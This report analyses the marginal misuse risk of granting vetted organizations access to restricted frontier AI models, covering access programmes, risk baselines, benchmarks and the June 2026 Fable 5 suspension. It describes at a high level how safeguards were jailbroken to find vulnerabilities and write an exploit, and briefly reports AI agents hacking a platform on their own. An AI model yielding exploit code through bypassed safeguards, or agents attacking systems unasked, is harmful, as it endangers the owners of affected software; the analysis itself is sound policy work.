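# The marginal misuse risk of giving vetted outside organizations access to unreleased frontier AI models

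## Who gets access to unreleased frontier models, and what do they get?

AI developers sometimes give selected companies, government agencies, auditors or researchers access to a model that the public cannot use, or to a less restricted version of one that it can. A vetted organization is one that the developer or a government has checked and approved for this access. Developers hold such models back because someone could do serious harm with them, mainly by breaking into computer systems but also by working on biological weapons. The marginal risk of access is the misuse that approving outsiders adds, given that the developer's own staff already have the model and that criminals and spies can already get a good deal of help from models on sale to the public. This risk depends heavily on what the outsiders receive.

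### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The term has no sharp boundary, but in 2026 it covers the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other developers. Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, train it further and remove its restrictions. Some developers publish the weights, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers or a cloud company's, and sell use of the model through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends requests to the model and receives its output, and the developer can record, filter or cut off this traffic.

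Vetted organizations can use an unreleased model without holding its weights. When Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to outside partners in April 2026, the partners reached it through Anthropic's API and three commercial cloud platforms, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Safeguards are measures that block or detect harmful use. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. They also use classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan traffic and stop a response when a request looks like misuse, and they keep logs to find abuse that the other safeguards missed. For an approved organization, a developer may turn off one of these safeguards and leave the rest on.

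Misuse is when a person sets out to do harm and a model makes it easier. Misuse uplift is the increase in what that person can achieve. An accident is harm that no user asked for, such as when OpenAI's own AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* attributes the hack to "rogue" agents. Vetting users helps against misuse but does little about an agent that causes harm on its own.

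### Three things called "unreleased"

The word "unreleased" covers three situations that carry quite different risks.

Sometimes no outside customer can use an unreleased model. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing, and delayed the release. ("Critical" is the level above "High" in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.) Within days it gave vetted defenders a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. The public could use neither model, but only GPT-5.6-Cyber was a case of outside access.

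A second kind is the early preview, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which partners use before the public has any version of the model. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from the first kind. The public learned of Mythos in March 2026 through a draft blog post accidentally made public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). When Anthropic announced the partner programme on 7 April, many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Mythos therefore probably looked like a purely internal model in March, although it was already being used on outsiders' code.

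The third kind is a version of a publicly available model with some safeguards lifted. Most access developers now grant is closer to this than to the early preview. A model can also move from one kind to another. The version of Astra that went on sale to the public in September will review and patch code but will not write proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations that a flaw can be attacked), and OpenAI planned to relax those limits for approved users, according to Android Central.

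### Mythos, Fable and the two gaps

The capability gap is the difference in capability between a restricted model and the best model available without approval. In April 2026, the public could not use Anthropic's Mythos in any form, and the most advanced model Anthropic sold was Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker who wanted Mythos-level help that spring had to gain access to Mythos itself or wait for a developer to sell an equally capable model.

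On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everybody and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Classifiers check whether each Fable request concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). If they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. In the company's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch. Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted.

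The two products are separated by a safeguard gap, the difference between what the same model will do for approved users and for ordinary users. The gap varies greatly with the task. On a benchmark of scientific research work, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for the current Fable and 75.3% for the current Mythos, and attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. On offensive hacking tasks, Anthropic found that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody in those tests tried to bypass them.

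When a restricted model differs from the public one only in its safeguards, an outsider can get the same capabilities without a vetted organization's access by jailbreaking the public model, which means wording or arranging requests in a way that defeats its safeguards. Anthropic's outside testers had found no universal jailbreak when Fable 5 launched, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a brief trial. During an early preview, there is no public model to jailbreak, so the same grant of access can add more risk before the public release than after it, even though the model is about equally strong.

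The safeguard gap also changes whenever the developer adjusts its classifiers. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2, in November 2026, than with the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were false alarms, but the only evidence outsiders have is Anthropic's own statement.

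OpenAI does it differently. Its Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol at the time of the August launch, without the outer screening that the public meets. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further, so that its weights are no longer the public ones. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login:

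| What the user has | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer screening changed almost nothing on these requests because the model's trained refusals remained. The further training removed those refusals. This was OpenAI's internal test, and it measured only whether the model complied, not how well it did the work. Still, "vetted access" at OpenAI can mean a slightly more convenient model or something close to a different product, so a count of approved organizations that combines the two tiers is a poor measure of risk.

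### Who the recipients are

Most known members are companies, typically ones that make software or run infrastructure that many others rely on. CrowdStrike, a security firm, was among the first partners for Mythos Preview. For most of the partners it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Government agencies are a smaller group. The Financial Times reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access to Mythos Preview, as had NATO, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

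Auditors get access to test the model, usually before other outsiders. Help Net Security reported that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, alongside the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design. The institute is a government agency doing an auditor's work, so the two categories overlap. The number of auditors with access is likely to grow. Six companies that signed a White House accord on AI, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

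Researchers are the last group to get access, and biology is the clearest example. In June Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place. An approval can therefore remove safeguards in one dangerous field without removing them in another. By November life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a standing Life Sciences Verification Program.

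Many more people receive a restricted model's output without being able to talk to it. Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to scan their own code with a product named Claude Security. Mythos runs the scan in the background, and the customer receives a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the worst risk comes from direct access, where a user can steer the model towards harm, and that someone who only receives a patch or an alert cannot do that. This seems right, but a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the risk depends a good deal on whether the customer really owns the code.

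In June, OpenAI similarly let approved security vendors use its models in the products and services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). By September, OpenAI's partners were offering more than 35 such products and services.

### How the programmes grew

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and added a specialist model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed on 7 April, with eleven named outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project.

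Anthropic gave partners early access so they could find and fix the flaws in their software before other developers reached the same level, which it expected to happen within 6 to 12 months. The window is the time between the first outside access to a capability and its availability without approval.

Both programmes then grew quickly. OpenAI introduced the Daybreak initiative in May, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 2 June Anthropic expanded Glasswing from roughly 50 partners to about 200, adding partners in more than 15 countries. By 3 September thousands of people in 2,000 "approved organizations and workspaces" were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The company also promised $1 billion in subsidized access and support, starting with organizations such as water utilities and community banks. OpenAI's 2,000 is not comparable with Anthropic's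 200, because one company may run several workspaces and OpenAI recommends the milder Blue tier to most defenders.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced its invitation-only arrangement with an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, to which security teams apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access (for teams that test systems by attacking them) and Specialized Access (for high-risk tests on systems such as power grids). Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, and individuals such as bug hunters can apply for Defense Access. Access now extends well beyond a closed group of large firms, and Anthropic expects to widen it further. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

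New models still go to a small number of users first, whatever the size of the access programme. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first when OpenAI released it on 5 November. OpenAI rates that model Critical, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). On 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations.

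### The US government's part

Until June 2026, developers chose their early customers themselves. That month, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework under which developers could choose to let federal officials examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Later in June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. OpenAI did not name the customers. It said it expected a wider release within weeks and did not want the procedure to become the norm.

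Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after their launch because a government directive barred foreign nationals from using them. It restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations only after the government agreed.

Accounts differ on how much the government decides. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official responded that the White House does not provide approvals for AI releases. Both could be true if officials pick the early customers but never formally approve a release.

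By September, companies could get advanced models before the public through a "trusted partner" programme, which The Information covered under the headline *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. The White House had not published its framework for reviewing models, and only large companies had read it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Without published criteria, outsiders cannot judge how careful the vetting is. The government also helps to review every application for Specialized Access in Anthropic's own programme.

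Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, objected to the suspension of Fable 5 on grounds that apply to any such decision. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and found no risk beyond those posed by other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, the suspension kept little from attackers, who could have used those models instead.

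## What does marginal risk mean, and compared with what?

Stamos's objection was about marginal risk, so it could hold even if Fable 5 was capable of harm. "Marginal" is used here as in economics, where the marginal cost of a loaf is the cost of baking one more. Marginal risk is the added risk, which can be tiny or huge, and nobody can tell which without specifying what they are comparing with.

The most careful version of the test comes from the debate over open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) tried to explain why research on the dangers of such models was so contentious. Its 25 co-authors came from universities, non-profits and companies, and some worked for organizations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They objected that researchers often showed that a model could help with something harmful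 without comparing it with what people could already use. For instance, a language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but people can also find such information on the internet.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues based their method on threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. One of their cases, the use of open-weight models to search software for flaws automatically, is closely related to access programmes.

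1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the people who would commit it and the resources they have. Lone hackers, small groups and states could all use flaw-finding tools, but they work in different ways and don't need the same help.
2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. They also need only one good flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them.
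3. Describe the existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw does not open everything. They scan their own code and pay outsiders who report bugs.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used open-weight models to automate this work. They also showed ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 a piece of code with a recently reported flaw, and both models spotted it.
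5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Defenders can use the same models, and researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that better models would not tilt the balance sharply towards attackers.

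On this evidence, they judged in February 2024 that the marginal risk was low, though much of that judgement rests on the assumptions in step 6. Stamos told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that AI models became better than humans at finding bugs in 2025, probably at about the level of Claude Opus 4.5 and the GPT-5 series. He said that people who know a little about security now use such models to find and exploit flaws every day. If he is right, the six steps are still useful, but the 2024 answer is too old to rely on.

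The same steps gave the opposite result for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had used Photoshop for this for years, so the existing risk was already high. But open image models let people without much skill make pictures of a specific person, many of the models run on a phone or laptop, and users can easily get around the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues called the marginal risk considerable despite the high baseline.

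### What earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues then took one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and scored how fully it covered the six steps. Six of the seven studies did not fully cover them. The researchers found that the studies of phishing, malware, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of marginal risk, and that those of voice-cloning scams and non-consensual sexual images gave only partial evidence.

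The gaps were often simple. Gopal and colleagues examined whether open-weight models could help untrained people obtain a pandemic pathogen, but did not compare this with what the same people could find on the internet or get from a closed model with its safeguards bypassed. Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but Kapoor and colleagues replied that distributing it probably costs much more than writing it, so cheaper text may not change much.

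The complete study was by Thiel and colleagues, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material. Their baseline was that less than 1% of the child sexual abuse material on the forums they studied was photorealistic and computer-generated. They could also trace most of the computer-generated material to one family of open image models, Stable Diffusion.

A study with a low score cannot by itself show whether risk increased, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that a low score does not make the study wrong. Reports about restricted models are open to the same criticism. A developer that announces how many flaws its model found has demonstrated a capability, but assessing marginal risk also requires knowing how many of those flaws a public model would have missed.

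### How the US government used the test

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, applied the idea a few months later in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president on open-weight models required by an executive order. NTIA assessed the risks specific to open weights and set aside the general risks of AI, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of such weights.

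Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the NTIA's admission that quantifying marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict perfectly what models will do. The NTIA therefore wanted the government to gather evidence and keep open the possibility of restrictions later. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, it wanted officials to track, among other things, how long capabilities in the leading proprietary models take to reach open ones. This lag matters even more for restricted models, because it limits how long an approved user has something that attackers cannot get.

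The NTIA's conclusion also depended on where it placed the burden of proof. The agency lacked good evidence of added risk and recommended against restrictions. A more cautious agency with the same evidence could have recommended restrictions until somebody showed that the added risk was small. The marginal-risk test does not settle which approach is right. A developer's claim that a grant of access adds no demonstrated risk is much weaker if nobody has looked for that risk.

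### From open weights to vetted access

Kapoor and colleagues traced both the benefits and the risks of models that anyone can download to five properties. Most of these properties weaken or disappear when an approved organization uses a model through an API, but nearly all of them return if the developer hands over the weights.

| Property of open-weight models | Approved organization with API access | Approved organization with the weights |
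|---|---|---|
| Broader access | Mostly vanishes | Shrinks, until somebody leaks a copy |
| Customization | Shrinks to what the developer allows | Remains |
| Local use | Vanishes for the model but not for its output | Remains |
| No recall | Vanishes for the model but not for its output | Remains |
| No monitoring | Shrinks | Remains, unless someone else runs the machines |

The biggest difference is how far access can spread. An access programme adds users from a known list of organizations, though each organization may have many. If outsiders receive the weights, a single leak can make them available to anyone. In 2023 Meta let researchers download its LLaMA models if they filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence. Somebody soon leaked the weights, and from then on anyone could get them. Meta's checks were much lighter than those of today's cyber programmes, but better vetting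 would only have made a leak less likely and could not have reversed one.

Customization is more complicated than the table shows. An API customer can usually train the refusals out of a model only if the developer offers further training as a service, and Kapoor and colleagues note that customers have stripped safeguards that way. In the cyber programmes, however, the developer has often done that training already, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Its users can do little to customize the model, but they still get much of what a misuser would want from customization.

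In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer on the day it received the government's order. No publisher of open weights could have recalled a model this way. But recall only stops future use. A customer who had already used Mythos to write an exploit or list unpatched flaws still had the results, and in cybersecurity a few hours of use may be enough to do damage.

Monitoring becomes a smaller problem but doesn't disappear. The developer can keep logs, and Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable, according to its statement as reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). But the logs are hard to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues point out that searching code for flaws is not in itself misuse, so a developer has to distinguish legitimate searches from malicious ones that look the same. This is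 harder with vetted users than with the public, because a penetration-testing company routinely sends requests that look like attacks.

Some arrangements fall between the two columns. Stamos understood that US government agencies use Anthropic's models on Amazon's hardware, which for an intelligence agency would mean Amazon's top-secret cloud. If so, the agency never holds the weights, but Amazon staff may be better able than Anthropic's to see what the agency does with the model.

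### Five baselines

The risk of giving an approved organization access can look alarming or trivial depending on what it is compared with, and people on both sides of the debate tend to pick one comparison without defending it. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several comparisons, including hypothetical ones. For restricted models, five are worth distinguishing.

A released model with its safeguards on, which is what an ordinary customer gets, is the right baseline for someone who would misuse a model if it were easy but would not work at it. This baseline usually makes the added risk from granting access look large, as in OpenAI's comparison of the public GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

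Released models with their safeguards bypassed are a better comparison for a determined criminal. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe because it is closed, and recommend checking how well its defences work. The strength of this baseline depends on the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class. A universal jailbreak of Fable would bring the public product close to Mythos, so vetted access would add little risk, whereas a narrow one would leave most of the gap between the two models. The difficulty of finding the jailbreak also matters, because a bypass that takes experts weeks to find does not help most criminals.

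Open-weight models give everyone a minimum level of capability that no developer can withdraw. On 16 June 2026, in the middle of the Fable dispute, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use the weights as they like. Stamos told Hendrix that it was only slightly behind Claude Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks and cheap to run on rented machines. He guaranteed that it could do everything the government objected to in Fable, but conceded that nobody had yet published evaluations of its security skills. Without those evaluations, a baseline that relies on his judgment is a guess, though perhaps a good one.

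The argument "our competitor already offers this" applies only to people who have access to the competitor's restricted model. If a bank is already in OpenAI's programme, a dishonest employee there gains little when Anthropic approves the bank too. But a criminal who steals a login from a company in Anthropic's programme never had OpenAI's restricted model, so that model's existence doesn't make the theft less serious.

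Unlike the other baselines, which are tools, the developer's own staff and contractors are people, so this comparison depends on how many people could misuse the model and how trustworthy they are. Some staff and contractors can use the model before any outsider does, possibly with fewer safeguards than any customer gets. One of them might misuse it, sell access or lose a password. If several hundred of them already have access, approving ten outsiders may increase the chance of such an event only slightly, provided the outsiders are as carefully chosen and as closely watched. A later section quantifies this comparison.

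The answers can differ widely. Suppose a developer gives a security firm a restricted model that can turn 40 of 50 known flaws into working exploits.

| Compared with | Exploits possible without the grant | Added by the grant |
|---|---|---|
| A released model, safeguards on | 2 | 38 |
| The best open-weight model | 15 | 25 |
| A released model, safeguards bypassed | 30 | 10 |
| A rival's restricted model | 39 | 1 |
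| The same model, used by the developer's staff | 40 | 0 |

All of these rows are correct. A critic could truthfully say that the grant makes an attacker twenty times as capable, and the developer could truthfully reply that it adds nothing that does not already exist. Which row applies depends on who the attacker is. A thief who steals the firm's password and cannot jailbreak anything would otherwise have used the open-weight model, so he gains 25 exploits. A thief who can jailbreak the released model gains 10. An employee of the firm who already has the rival's model gains one exploit.

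The zero in the last row means that somebody in the world could already do all this. The grant can still add risk if that person is a trusted engineer and the grant extends the ability to a careless one. The decision is between a world with the grant and a world without it, and the world without it contains all five baselines at once. A fair estimate therefore needs to cover how many more people could misuse the model and how much more each could do with it than with the best alternative available to them. The staff baseline helps estimate the number of people, and the comparisons between models help estimate what each person gains.

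### The Fable 5 suspension

The clearest public dispute over baselines began on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, when the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The directive barred access by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody.

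The government's letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells Anthropic's models. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named competitors' products that outsiders could test for themselves, so a false claim would have been risky.

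By then Stamos had organized an open letter to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director. It had more than 40 signatories by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* later reported 126. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and pointed to GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi. Stamos added that GPT-5.5 had no classifier to block such requests, so Amazon's researchers had got past a barrier that other models did not have.

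This is a strong argument about what Amazon got out of Fable, and the suspension also took a good tool away from defenders. The argument is weaker as a defence of the safeguards. Anthropic compared the outputs in Amazon's report, but someone else might get more out of a trick that worked once. By Anthropic's own account, the model behind Fable's safeguards was better at exploiting software than all but the most skilled human experts. A government official might reasonably have worried more about what a later report would show than about what Amazon had found.

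Anthropic answered that the trick had only worked on requests within its safety margin, which are probably harmless but which it blocks on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It also said that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is somewhat reassuring, though it is Anthropic's account of what the researchers concluded.

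The argument barely applies to Mythos 5, which the government suspended in the same order. Stamos told Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. In his interview with Hendrix, he similarly said that Mythos could work through the whole Linux kernel for hours and then write complete exploits. He added that GPT-5.5 would not refuse such a request, but a model can comply with a request and still do the work badly. So by Stamos's own account, Mythos added some capability beyond that of the public models. The case for restoring vetted partners' access therefore had to rest on who they were and what good they would do with it.

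Some security specialists noticed the tension. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security startup, said the statements in the letter "contradict each other", according to SC Media. He also observed that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the directive, criticized some signatories for playing down a model they had earlier described as a threat.

The directive also shows that the staff baseline is open to dispute. A developer may take its employees' access as given and assess how much risk outsiders add. By barring Anthropic's foreign staff, the US government treated some of that employee access as a risk itself.

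The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. Anthropic had agreed to coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use, according to Steptoe, a law firm. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. If Anthropic's tests of the other models were right, the classifier made Fable less useful and barely hindered attackers, who could make the same request to GPT-5.5.

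Afterwards Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The first of these, the capability score, measures marginal risk relative to widely available tools, including weaker AI models. A jailbreak scores low if those tools can already do the same thing.

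### The shifting baseline

That score will fall over time even if the jailbreak never changes, because the weaker models keep improving. The open letter also relied on a shifting baseline. Its signatories cited Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models as evidence that Fable added little, so Anthropic's earlier releases were being used to justify the next one. Stamos himself said that people were already using those earlier models to exploit flaws every day. Comparing a new model with them can show that it adds little risk, but not that the total risk is acceptable.

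Suppose each new model or grant of access increases expected misuse by 5% over the level just before it. Most people would call each increase small, but after ten of them expected misuse would be 63% higher than at the start.

Developers who each assess only their own marginal risk can also overlook harm they cause together. Suppose two developers have equally capable restricted models, and each is considering whether to admit the same thousand organizations. Each reasons that the other will admit them anyway, so its own decision adds nothing, and both go ahead. The marginal risk of each decision, given the other, is close to zero, and so is the sum of the two, even though the developers have together given a dangerous tool to a thousand organizations that did not have it before.

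The best reply is that the comparison still holds for the decision at hand. If attackers can already use GPT-5.5, turning off Fable will not stop them, even if the series of releases that led there was regrettable. Blaming the last developer in the chain does not reduce the risk that the others created. This is a good answer for someone deciding about one model in June, but it does not help a regulator who has to consider the whole series.

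The regulator can also keep a second, fixed baseline. It could compare each grant of access with the models on sale on a set date, say 1 January 2026, and total the risk added since then. The method of Kapoor and colleagues does not rule this out. They also state that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it does not weigh benefits against risks or account for the downsides of holding a model back. The objection is strongest against people who base the whole decision on marginal risk, which was never meant to be used that way.

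Defenders' progress may offset some of the drift. A model that was dangerous in April may be much less so by October if companies have patched the flaws it could find. Stamos was unsure whether software has a finite number of flaws, which defenders are now working through, or whether each better model will find new ones. In the second case, defenders could work for years and still not catch up.

Baselines also differ in whether they can go down again. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a developer can fairly treat what they make possible as permanent. But a rival's owner or a government can withdraw a closed model in an afternoon, as events on 12 June showed. Developers who point to each other's closed models are therefore relying on a baseline that they could jointly change.

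Several developers have nonetheless written such comparisons into their own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, under which the company might lower its required safeguards because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

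The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses comparison more narrowly. A developer can do less testing on a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The developer must know the reference model well, so in practice it is more likely to use one of its own earlier models than a competitor's. This makes it hard to justify a model's risks by pointing to a less careful competitor, though risk could still increase gradually from one of the developer's own models to the next.

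OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's is the most useful of these conditions. If every developer kept such a promise, none could use the clause to lower its safeguards to another's level, and the race to the bottom would stop. But one capable developer without such a rule is enough to bring the others' safeguards down to just above its own.

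## How much more can restricted models do than released ones, and for how long?

A developer that defends a grant of access by comparing its model with others needs test results to support the comparison. Cybersecurity now has quite a few. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was well ahead of any model on sale at turning software flaws into working attacks. By November, the best restricted model was only modestly better than Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, when testers switched off Opus's safeguards. The difference is much larger with the safeguards on, so most of what an approved organization gains today comes from the difference in safeguards.

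### The newest models compared

In November Anthropic published scores on two cybersecurity tests:

| Model | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |
| Opus 5.5, safeguards off | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |

CyScenarioBench, developed by the company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out a simulated attack from start to finish. The score is the share of runs the model completes, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), so a model that fails at the last step gets no credit for that run. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test counts how many of 1,829 publicly recorded flaws a model finds again. Mythos 5.2 found about 1,640 and Opus 5.5 about 1,490. Both models' training data may have included descriptions of some of these flaws, which would raise both scores.

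Opus 5.5 went on general sale in September, three weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved users, and it beat Mythos 5.1 on both tests. For about seven weeks, Anthropic's strongest hacking model by these two measures was therefore a generally available one, Opus 5.5, with its safeguards removed. Approved organizations can get Opus 5.5 without those safeguards, because Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as Mythos.

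Even Mythos 5.2's lead may be smaller than the table suggests. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote from Anthropic saying that the model is roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on the company's other evaluations. The footnote is probably accurate, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to play down its new model.

One customer, an unnamed security firm, gave Anthropic a figure close to what a marginal-risk estimate needs. According to Help Net Security, the firm said that every other frontier model it tried had missed the same one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Each remaining bug had therefore been found by at least one other model. The result depends on how long the firm let each model search, and outsiders cannot check it.

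An attacker can also try more than once. If Opus 5.5 failed purely at random, two attempts would raise its success rate on CyScenarioBench from 67.6% to about 90%, which is higher than Mythos 5.2's rate on one attempt. In practice, some scenarios are probably too hard for Opus 5.5 even with repeated attempts, and a failed attack on a real company may alert the defenders. Even so, a patient attacker loses little by using a model that scores nine points lower on a single attempt.

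Anthropic's table also gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber 61% on CyScenarioBench, 15 points below Mythos 5.2. According to a note under the table, the laboratories' scores come from different tasks, so OpenAI's restricted model may not be weaker. But Epoch AI checked with Irregular in June and learned that the laboratories' numbers were comparable. The test may have changed since then. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, it is safer to compare only models from the same developer.

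### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To break into a system through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit for it. The restricted models' lead has been almost entirely in writing exploits.

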